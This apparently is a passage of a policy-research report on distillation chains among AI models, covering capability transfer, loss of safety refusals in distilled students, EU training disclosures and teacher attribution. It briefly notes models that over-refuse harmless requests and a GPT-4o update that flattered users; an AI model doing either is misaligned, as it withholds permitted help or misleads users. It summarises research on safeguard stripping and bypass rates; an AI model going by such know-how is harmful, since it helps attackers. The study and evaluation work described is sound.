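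*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) gives separate evidence on two ways of building on an intermediary model, starting from its weights and training on its outputs. The researchers cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 4 billion parameters. Cutting it to 8 billion first gave 12% better results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than cutting it to 4 billion in one step. For the last round of training, however, the original model was a better teacher than the 8-billion-parameter one. A developer at the end of a second-hand chain doesn't have the original model to use as a teacher.

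Experiments with longer chains suggest that losses don't simply multiply. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) ran ten generations of a 125-million-parameter model, each learning partly or wholly from the previous one's text. Accuracy on common facts barely fell when the facts stayed the same, but when facts changed between generations, accuracy dropped and outdated answers built up. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait, not a skill, through ten generations and found a large loss at the first step, then slow decay. If skills decay the same way, applying 70% at every step is too pessimistic for long chains.

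The distillation method also affects what passes. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used several teachers made from one starting model. One had learned new facts, another had learned a new way to combine facts it already had, and a third had learned both. Students trained by on-policy distillation picked up the skill but not the facts, probably because the student writes the text itself and rarely writes facts it doesn't know, so the teacher has nothing to reward. Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to pass capability from Inkling to Inkling-Small, which may therefore have learned more of Inkling's ways of working than of its knowledge.

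### How much distillation explains the strength of Chinese models

Soon after Anthropic's accusations in February 2026, Nathan Lambert estimated the size of the alleged traffic from Moonshot and MiniMax in his Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert arrived at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The supervised training set for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion. Claude output in the alleged volume could noticeably improve a model's post-training, though Lambert doubted that it was a crucial factor.

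The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. At 1,000 tokens each, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's set. Lambert also argues, independently of token counts, that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning. In that training, the student has to learn from its own attempts, which another company's model can't supply, and generating them takes most of the computing.

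Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, places most of the benefit at the start of post-training, where about a million prompts with good answers can give a model its initial reasoning ability. Distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it is behind, such as research-level physics. Lambert expects distillation's share of final performance to keep falling as reinforcement learning grows. Lambert has a stake in the subject, having written in Interconnects that the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, but that is also a reason to take the practical detail seriously.

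The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, sees a larger threat. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from October 2026, cites both more than 44.8 million alleged exchanges with Claude and a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

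By November 2025, several months after Moonshot's alleged collection began, the gap had grown again to about 9 points. Distillation may still have helped, since American laboratories were improving too and copied data takes months to reach a released model. But the timing makes the curve poor evidence that distillation drove the convergence.

DeepSeek's low exchange count is weak evidence that distillation barely mattered to it. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot or MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. Lambert called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges on its next model negligible. The comparison is a good reason not to rank laboratories by their exchange counts. But the count covers only Claude and only what Anthropic detected, and OpenAI had separately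 accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. Also, if 1,000 examples can nearly double a model's score on AIME, 150,000 well-chosen ones could teach a narrow skill.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to measure the benefit of distillation by how much compute it saves. Judging by models distilled from R1, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and of hundreds or more on MATH. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the reduction across a broad range of tasks is several-fold but less than tenfold, which would narrow the gap between a typical Chinese laboratory and a leading American one without closing it. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the investor Kevin Xu expects that losing access to American models would set some laboratories back only temporarily, and would affect independent ones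 most.

These estimates are compatible. Distillation probably saved some Chinese laboratories a meaningful amount of time and computing, especially for skills they were just starting to develop. None of the evidence supports the claim that it accounts for most of what their models can do.

### Why Inkling's share is so hard to isolate

The amount of capability that Inkling gained from Kimi K2.5 is unknown, although Inkling's developer has disclosed more than most. Compute is a poor measure of contribution, since the s1 training run took only 26 minutes and raised the model's AIME score by 23 points. Inkling's early fine-tuning was small beside the 30 million or more reinforcement-learning attempts that followed, but this doesn't show that K2.5 contributed only a small fraction of the capability.

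The two stages also affect each other. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries and gets 16 attempts at each question, the number DeepSeek used for R1. The chance of at least one success to learn from is about 0.16% per question. If a little fine-tuning raises the success rate to one in 100, that chance becomes about 15%. The teacher's examples would then have raised the final score a great deal, even though they barely changed the score before reinforcement learning.

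In such a case, no division into shares is correct. For example, a base model might score 40, and fine-tuning alone would raise it to 45, reinforcement learning alone to 50, and both together to 75. Fine-tuning accounts for 5 points of the gain, reinforcement learning for 10, and the other 20 need both. Someone can therefore credit the teacher with anywhere from 5 to 25 points, depending on whether they want to play its role down or up.

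Thinking Machines could narrow this down by training Inkling again without the K2.5 data, which would show whether Inkling needed a teacher at all. It could also replace that data with an equal amount from another teacher, to test whether Inkling needed K2.5 in particular. Inkling might do much worse without any starter data but just as well with another teacher's.

Even a precise estimate of how much Inkling gained from K2.5 wouldn't show how much came from Claude, because it would include whatever Moonshot developed itself. It would set an upper limit on what Claude contributed through K2.5. That limit probably differs from skill to skill. Inkling is well ahead of K2.5 on Terminal-Bench, for example, and imitating K2.5 probably doesn't explain that lead. Reinforcement learning is a much more likely explanation.

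## Checking which safeguards survive

A student model doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's safeguards along with its skills. It can learn much of the teacher's ability in mathematics or coding but few of its refusals, so the safety record of A or B is weak evidence about C's safety.

### Why skills and safeguards separate

Some of a closed model's safeguards are in the model itself, which is trained to refuse some requests. Others are in the service around it, which uses filters to block harmful prompts and answers, monitors for misuse, and can ban accounts.

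None of the service's safeguards reach B, because they run on the owner's side. B's developer can publish a filter with the weights, but anyone who runs the weights can switch it off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). The developer also can't recall a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside tests found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't reverse an update to its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people download that model more than 3 million times a month.

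Refusals are part of the teacher model's own behaviour, so a student could copy them. But distillation corrects the student only on the prompts in its training data. A developer who wants a good coding model collects answers about code and will probably discard any refusals, since they contain no code. DeepSeek gave R1 a stage of reinforcement learning for safety, using a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek documents no such training for the smaller models it distilled from R1.

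If C's developer trains a separate model on B's outputs, C starts with whatever refusals its own base model had. If the developer instead fine-tunes B's weights, C starts with B's refusals, but the new training may unintentionally weaken them. Anyone who has the weights can also remove refusals deliberately, and Casper and colleagues report that people have done this to thousands of open-weight text models.

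### What happens to refusals in practice

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. On HADES, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the chat models resisted 80% of attacks, while the distilled reasoning models resisted 20%. The reasoning models in the study scored 70.8% on MATH-500, against 49.8% for the chat models.

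The 60-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that the students lost refusals during distillation. DeepSeek built its 7- and 8-billion-parameter students from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, not from the chat-tuned versions that had learned to refuse, so the students may never have had those refusals.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used small chat models from three families as students, all of which did refuse harmful requests at the start. They distilled a larger model of the same family into each student, using Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each student on Dolly's own answers, with no teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so higher is worse.

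| Student | Safety test | Before | Fine-tuned, no teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

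Distillation weakened refusals in every row, while the students' scores for following ordinary instructions rose by 6 to 9 points. Fine-tuning without a teacher weakened refusals about as much as distillation did for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Qwen on both tests. In the other three rows, distillation did at least twice as much damage. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from further training of any kind, and some from distillation itself.

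The size of the effect is hard to predict, since it varied with both the test and the format of the training text. Llama barely changed on SORRY-Bench but got more than three times worse on HarmBench. When the training text left out the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's, Gemma's figure fell from 51.4% to 19.2%, though its gain in following instructions also shrank.

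These experiments compare students with their own earlier versions or with related models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, also looked at teachers, in a setting where the training was meant to teach safety. They gave seven reasoning models a written safety policy with each prompt, collected their reasoning and answers, filtered out unsafe ones, and trained six smaller models on the rest without the policy text. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers but did not reliably produce safer students.

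The students were also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that, on many of the prompts a student had failed, more than half of its answers were safe. The unsafe answers were closer to what the student's original model would have written, which suggests that the old behaviour persisted alongside the new reasoning. Choosing the answer that least resembled the original model's output reduced successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35%, depending on the test. C's base model may therefore affect its safety as much as its teacher does.

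Developers can deliberately transfer safeguards to a student model, though this sometimes weakens its reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), one of DeepSeek's distilled models gained 25.3% in safety after training on data written by Qwen3-8B, but its reasoning got noticeably worse. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly every harmless request as well as the harmful ones, but its students learned the safety behaviour without the excess refusals.

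### Zhipu's open-weight models and cyberattacks

The gap between a model's skills and its safeguards matters most when those skills are dangerous. Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), one of the six companies in the September advisory, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested the model on its own servers.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known software flaws, with no malicious purpose stated. The model would have scored well on a test made up only of openly malicious questions. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI calls its results a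 lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and did not remove the model's built-in refusals.

GLM-5.3 followed in August, but Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards and published them on the 28th. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reproduces the company's own scores on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can turn a known flaw into an attack, which rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders, at 57.2. The test set-ups may differ, but Zhipu's figure for the older model is close enough to CAISI's to make its figure for the newer one believable.

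CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, cite that finding and add Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, and Claude's safeguards include filters that downloaded weights would not have. The comparison is a fair guide to what an attacker can obtain, but it is weak evidence about which company better trained its model to refuse.

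A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China puts the price of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at "a few thousand dollars in compute". The report's foreword gives no breakdown of that figure. Even if the true price is ten times higher, a criminal group could afford it, and it would be tiny compared with the cost of training such a model.

The committees also say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to trail by six months in cybersecurity. But Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model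 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model.

None of this shows that GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from distillation. Zhipu trained the model specifically for cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A closed model that refuses exploit work may even limit how well models distilled from it can do such work, which is one explanation offered for Kimi K3's weakness at computer security.

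British and American government testers examined K3 in July. CAISI reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In the commentary published by the research institute LawAI, Sokhansanj argues that nobody has measured how much distillation adds to such dangers, and asks CAISI to study whether it passes safeguards on or strips them away. The small-model experiments partly answer the question about safeguards, but Sokhansanj's objection still holds for dangerous skills in leading models. Sokhansanj also asks whether open models already on the market would give an attacker the same help.

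### Inkling's safeguards

In Inkling's case, safety scores went up along the chain. Thinking Machines Lab tested it on FORTRESS, which contains adversarially worded harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
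| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.2% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |

Inkling scored 24 points higher than Kimi K2.5, one of its teachers, on harmful requests and only about 2 points lower on harmless ones. It also outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model. Evidently, a model can refuse harmful requests well even if one of its teachers refuses them poorly. The company says it applied mitigations before release but doesn't describe them in the model card, so the improvement could come from safety training, other teachers or the choice of data.

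All nine models scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, another test in the same card. An evaluator who used only that test would have found no difference between K2.5 and Inkling.

These are the developer's own results for the model as released, and someone with the weights could remove the refusals they depend on. Thinking Machines Lab therefore also tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed, and concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That baseline shifts as new models are released, and GLM-5.3 raised it only six weeks later. The company admits that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and recommends that developers add separate filters.

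### What to test in C

Wang gives a definition that helps in planning the tests. Let $T$ be the teacher, $S$ the student and $c$ some property that the main benchmark doesn't measure. The loss in that property is

$$\Delta_c(T,S)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_c}\left[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\phi_c(S,x)\big)\right]$$

Here $D_c$ is a set of inputs on which the property matters, $\phi_c$ is what the evaluator observes, and $d_c$ measures the difference between the two models. For refusals, $D_c$ could be 100 borderline requests, half harmful and half harmless, with $\phi_c$ equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. If $d_c$ is the absolute difference, $\Delta_c$ is the share of requests that one model refuses and the other answers.

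Suppose the teacher refuses 45 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones, while the student refuses 25 of each. Each refuses 50 of the 100 requests, so their overall refusal rates match. But they differ on at least 40 requests, and $\Delta_c$ is at least 0.4.

Wang accepts that a difference between student and teacher isn't always a fault. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored only 55.1% on the harmless FORTRESS requests, and a student would be better if it didn't copy that. The evaluator should judge C against what its intended use requires, and treat results for A and B as hints about where to look.

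| Test in C | Reason to test afresh |
|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests, with several answers sampled for each | Distilled students can give safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt |
| Harmful work presented as a plain technical task, over many turns | GLM-5.2 refused malicious questions but helped build exploits |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | In Kini and colleagues' study, models fine-tuned on reasoning traces refused 83% of ordinary ethics questions, against under 1% for the chat models |
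| Toxic language, bias and leaks of personal data | In the same study, toxicity more than doubled after that fine-tuning |
| Dangerous skills with refusals suppressed | C's users can remove its refusals, and its later training may have added skills that B lacked |
| The whole product, with and without its filters | A's filters stayed with A, and C's operator may run different ones or none |

The evaluator should run these tests on the exact weights and settings that C's users will get. CAISI, which tested the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2, warns that tests run through Zhipu's own service may give different results, especially for safeguards. A passing result also no longer applies once someone trains C further, even on harmless data. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiment, one round of training on ordinary instructions tripled the Llama model's failures on HarmBench.

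## Tracing a model's ancestry on paper

Anyone who has to test or license C will want to know which models it descends from. The easiest way to find out is to read what its developer has published, although developers leave a lot out.

### Drawing the graph

A model's ancestry can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each model or dataset and an arrow from each one to whatever a developer made from it. Each arrow has a label showing its route: weights, outputs, or data preparation (where a model only cleaned or selected the data). A note next to the label cites the document that supports the arrow.

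The search starts with C and works backwards. The model card, the short description published with a release, usually gives the licence and the base model, if there was one. The technical report is the best place to look for teachers, especially its section on post-training. If it names a dataset, the dataset's card may identify the model that generated the answers. Hugging Face also keeps metadata for each repository, including tags that link a model to its parent and its training datasets. A model offered in the European Union should also have an official training summary. Developers sometimes mention things in launch posts and staff comments that they leave out of the formal documents.

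Then do the same for every model and dataset found, until the documents stop naming new ones.

### Where the names drop out

Renaming a model can obscure which model it was built from. For example, Cursor trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further and sold the result as Composer 2. If the developer doesn't mention the base model, readers can't trace the new model's ancestry on paper.

Developers that mix several datasets usually don't publish the proportions and may not name every source. Inkling's launch announcement, for example, identifies K2.5 as one ancestor, but Thinking Machines didn't name the others or say how many there were.

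Rewriting is more misleading, because the model that wrote the final text may not be the one that supplied its content. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who collected answers from OpenAI's o1 had GPT-4o mini translate them, so GPT-4o mini wrote the words in about half of the final examples, though the solutions came from o1. The researchers named both models, but a dataset card that named only the translator would leave out the actual teacher.

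Small helper models are the easiest to miss. A developer may accurately describe a corpus as web documents without mentioning the model that converted them from PDFs or chose which ones to keep. Interconnects gives olmOCR as an example of such a converter. A helper that only filters leaves no text of its own in the data, and any closed model used to train the helper is even harder to trace.

Most developers also name only the nearest parent. Thinking Machines names Inkling as the teacher of Inkling-Small, but a reader has to go to Inkling's launch announcement to find K2.5. A K2.5 page hosted by NVIDIA describes continued pre-training of Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion tokens and lists the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". A reader can trace four models this way, using documents from two companies, but the link to Claude still depends on accusations by Anthropic and the US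 government.

### The European Union's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form and explains how to fill it in. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027. One stated purpose is to reveal whether developers have used public models to train others, "in particular through model distillation".

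Two fields on the form concern ancestry. Under "Model dependencies", a provider that modified or fine-tuned an existing model on the EU market must name that model. In the section on synthetic data, a provider that trained directly on another model's outputs must name the general-purpose models that generated the data, if those are on the market, and link to their summaries where available. The Commission wants a description of any other generating models, including the provider's own unreleased ones. In principle, a reader could follow the links from one summary to the next and reconstruct a whole chain.

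Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) is dated 15 July, the day the company released Inkling. Its answers look like this beside the company's other documents:

| Document | Information about other models |
|---|---|
| Launch announcement | Synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 |
| Model card | Some data "synthetically generated or augmented"; K2.5 appears only as a benchmark rival |
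| General data documentation | The company uses synthetic data; no model named |
| EU summary, model dependencies | "N/A. This model is the first version of its kind released." |
| EU summary, synthetic data | Internal and third-party models; none named |

The "N/A" is probably a fair answer, though it looks evasive next to the launch announcement. The Commission defines a dependency as a model that the provider modified, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling's weights from scratch. The published weights support this. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka puts Inkling at 41 billion active parameters and K2.5 at 32 billion, and describes several unusual components in Inkling, such as short convolutions in every layer. These differences make it very unlikely that Inkling was made by continuing to train K2.5. The explanation about a "first version" suggests that the company thought the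 field was about earlier versions of Inkling, a slightly different question with the same answer.

The answer on synthetic data is much harder to defend. Thinking Machines wrote that it used internal and third-party models for various jobs in its data pipeline, including augmentation and evaluation, "and to generate examples". The Commission exempts models that only clean or enrich data, which might cover some of the augmentation, but not models that generate examples. K2.5 was free to download, so it seems to be one of the models "available on the market" that the provider has to name. Even if it didn't count as being on the EU market, the form would still call for some information about it.

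The Commission says it had already taken confidentiality into account when it limited this field mostly to names, which weakens any argument from a provider that the law requires only a summary and protects trade secrets. Secrecy might explain why the company didn't name its other teachers, but it doesn't explain why it left out K2.5, because the company had published K2.5's role in the launch announcement and Axios reported it the same day.

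The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, evaluated the summary on 20 July. In *Inkling* (2026), AIAL gave it a C+ for both transparency (67.23%) and usefulness (70.77%), deducting points mainly for general information where the form encourages detail. AIAL classed Inkling as a new model, not a fine-tuned one, and gave full marks for correctness to the general information section, which contains the "N/A". The section on synthetic and other data scored 63.64% for transparency and 58.62% for usefulness, with zero for how well readers could understand it.

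AIAL also gave the synthetic data section 100% for consistency, so the mismatch with the launch announcement doesn't seem to have lowered the score. The grade is best read as a measure of how well Thinking Machines filled in the form, not of how completely it disclosed Inkling's teachers. Willison called the company's model card much shorter than is usual for American laboratories and found "almost nothing of interest" in its general data documentation.

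Even a completed form would leave gaps in the graph. The exemption for cleaning and enriching removes most helper models. Providers don't have to reveal the exact mix of their data, so a teacher that generated a thousand examples can look the same as one that generated a billion.

Public datasets create a bigger gap for second-hand distillation. If someone has published a dataset of K2.5's answers, a developer who downloads it reports it as a public dataset, not as synthetic data. The developer must name the dataset only if it is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. Olmo 3's supervised training set had about 20 billion tokens, so a dataset of that size could strongly affect post-training and still get only a general description. That description doesn't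 have to name the model that generated the data.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, about two weeks after Inkling's release. It can request corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office checks whether providers have filled in the form properly, but the Commission's notice rules out checks on whether a provider used specific content. A developer that had secretly distilled a closed model could therefore omit this with little risk that the form alone would reveal the distillation, while disclosing it would mean publishing evidence against itself.

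### Nemotron, Olmo and Composer 2

Some developers disclose much more than the EU form requires. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are among the very few with public post-training datasets, and he describes them as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. The American research institute Ai2, where Lambert worked on Olmo, also publishes its training data and acknowledges using both open and closed models as teachers.

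When a model's training data is public, outsiders can learn more than the names of its teachers. If the dataset labels which teacher produced each example, they can count a teacher's examples and see which subjects those examples cover. With enough computing power, they could also remove one teacher's examples, repeat the training, and measure what that teacher contributed. Nobody outside Thinking Machines can do this for Inkling.

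But Nvidia can disclose only its own use of other models. It can publish every answer it collected from a Chinese model and still not know which other models' outputs that model was trained on. A graph drawn from documents also risks penalizing openness, because the number of arrows reflects how much a developer disclosed at least as much as how much it borrowed. Nemotron and Olmo will appear to have many teachers, while a model from a secretive developer may appear to have none.

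Cursor did not disclose Composer 2's base model at launch, but it was publicly confirmed about two days later. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026), Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, and a developer then found evidence that it was built on K2.5. Other accounts differ on who discovered this. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, while The Decoder credits Moonshot's own employees. These accounts are compatible if users noticed the references and Moonshot's staff then investigated. Moonshot confirmed the connection in its statement of 20 March, which Willison reproduces, and Cursor had confirmed it by the next day.

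Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base model, K2.5, accounted for roughly 25% of Composer 2's total compute, according to eWeek. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as had gone into K2.5. The Decoder instead reports the figure as a quarter of the *pre-training*. Composer 2 started from K2.5's weights in either case, so the graph is the same. In the EU form, a base like this would belong under "Model dependencies" if Cursor's changes were large enough to make Cursor the new model's provider.

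The disclosure also helps trace later models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, is also based on K2.5. It lists Composer 2.5 as having 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, the same as K2.5. A match like this is a useful clue when a developer hasn't named the base model. Parameter counts don't provide this clue when a model has learned only from another's outputs, because the student can be any size.

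### How often the record breaks

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) measured these losses across Hugging Face, where most open-weight models are published. They collected data on 1.86 million models and used the models' tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants in a tree spanning five generations.

About 67% of the models had a model card. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The models furthest from the source, which a buyer is most likely to have, therefore come with less documentation.

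Hugging Face's family trees cover fine-tuned models, compressed copies, small add-ons called adapters, and merges of several models, all of which reuse a parent's weights. The trees have no category for learning from another model's outputs, so Inkling would appear with no parent. For the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers, the tree could list Qwen or Llama as the parent but would leave out R1. Anyone using the trees to look for second-hand distillation will therefore find only the links where one model reuses another's weights.

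Licences also change between parent and child. Laufer and colleagues found a different licence on the child in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links, or about 48,000 cases. Some of these changes are harmless, but most were from restrictive licences to more open ones. Models under Google's Gemma licence, for instance, most often had children labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT. Replacing the Gemma licence with one that any developer can use removes a clue to the child's parent.

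In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences further, into finished software. They collected data on 364,917 datasets, 1,627,519 models and 136,375 software repositories. For each link with known licences, they checked whether the later licence conflicted with the earlier one, using a compatibility matrix (a table of which licences can follow which). They also tried two existing matrices, one from the EU and one from an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues.

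| Link | Links with a known result | Conflicts, new matrix | Conflicts, EU matrix | Conflicts, Jiang matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The study's headline figure of 35.5% depends heavily on the choice of matrix. Nearly 85% of the conflicts it counts involve a model with an AI-specific licence, which may ban certain uses, inside an application with a permissive licence. Without those conflicts, the rate would be about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues have good reason to include AI-specific licences, because the older matrices were designed for ordinary software and largely miss their restrictions. But they note that an application's own code can carry a different licence as long as the developer includes the model's terms. The 35.5%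 is therefore better evidence that the model's terms are no longer visible than that over a third of these developers broke them. The legal effect depends on the wording of each licence.

A follow-up, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), looked for licence documents in 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. Among the chains labelled permissive throughout, 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. When a dataset did come with its licence text and a notice naming the owner, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Only 5.75% of applications built on properly documented models kept the notice.

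The team started with 152,246 models, which included every model with at least one "like" on Hugging Face, plus those models' ancestors. It could link only 39,942 (26%) to a training dataset, even when it counted datasets listed by an ancestor. The models' cards referred to 12,514 different datasets, 2,321 of which the team couldn't match to anything on the site. The share of all models that can be linked to a dataset is probably lower than 26%, since models without likes tend to have worse documentation.

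Closed services leave even less of a record. In their 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues could not trace proprietary models to their training data because the owners rarely disclose it. They also report, as a preliminary finding, that 81.5% of the repositories using these services carry permissive licences. If one of those repositories includes a dataset of Claude's or GPT's answers, someone who downloads it will see the permissive licence but may never learn that the provider's terms applied to the person who collected the answers.

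## Testing a model for its teachers

A student picks up some of its teacher's phrasing and sentence structure along with its skills. Attribution tests use these patterns to estimate which of several candidate teachers the student learned from. A tester can run them without the teacher's owner's help, whereas a watermark works only if the owner put it into the outputs beforehand. If C's developer started from B's weights, a tester can compare the two models' weights, which is far more reliable than comparing their text.

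### Comparing a student's answers with candidate teachers' answers

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, describe a test called SCOUT that needs only text. The tester chooses a pool of candidate teachers, puts the same 200 prompts to the student and to every candidate, and then follows these steps:

1. Replace each word in the first 2,000 characters of every answer with its part of speech, and count each run of three to five. "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb.
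2. Average each candidate's counts over all the prompts to get its profile. Discard the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates.
3. For each prompt, measure the distance between the student's answer and each profile. This is one minus the cosine similarity, and it is 0 when the patterns occur in the same proportions.
4. Adjust each distance for how close the other candidates come to the same profile, since some models write much like everyone else.

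The adjusted score for student $S$ and candidate $T$ over $N$ prompts is

$$Z(S,T)=\frac{1}{\sigma(T)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)\big]$$

Here $\delta_i(S,T)$ is the distance on prompt $i$, $\mu_i(T)$ is the other candidates' average distance from $T$ on that prompt, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. The lowest score marks the best match.

Suppose a student's average distance is 0.30 from candidate P and 0.25 from candidate Q. If other models average 0.42 from P with a spread of 0.06, and 0.28 from Q with a spread of 0.03, the student's scores are −2 for P and −1 for Q. P is therefore the better match, even though the student is closer to Q in raw distance. The tester names P as the teacher only if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a threshold fitted on other students, and otherwise names no teacher.

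Jang and colleagues tried this on twelve public models that various groups had made from DeepSeek's R1-distilled Qwen models, mostly through reinforcement learning. Of ten candidates, R1 was the best match for all twelve models on each of four prompt sets. The original Qwen models, before distillation, did not match R1. The signature therefore survived a good deal of later training.

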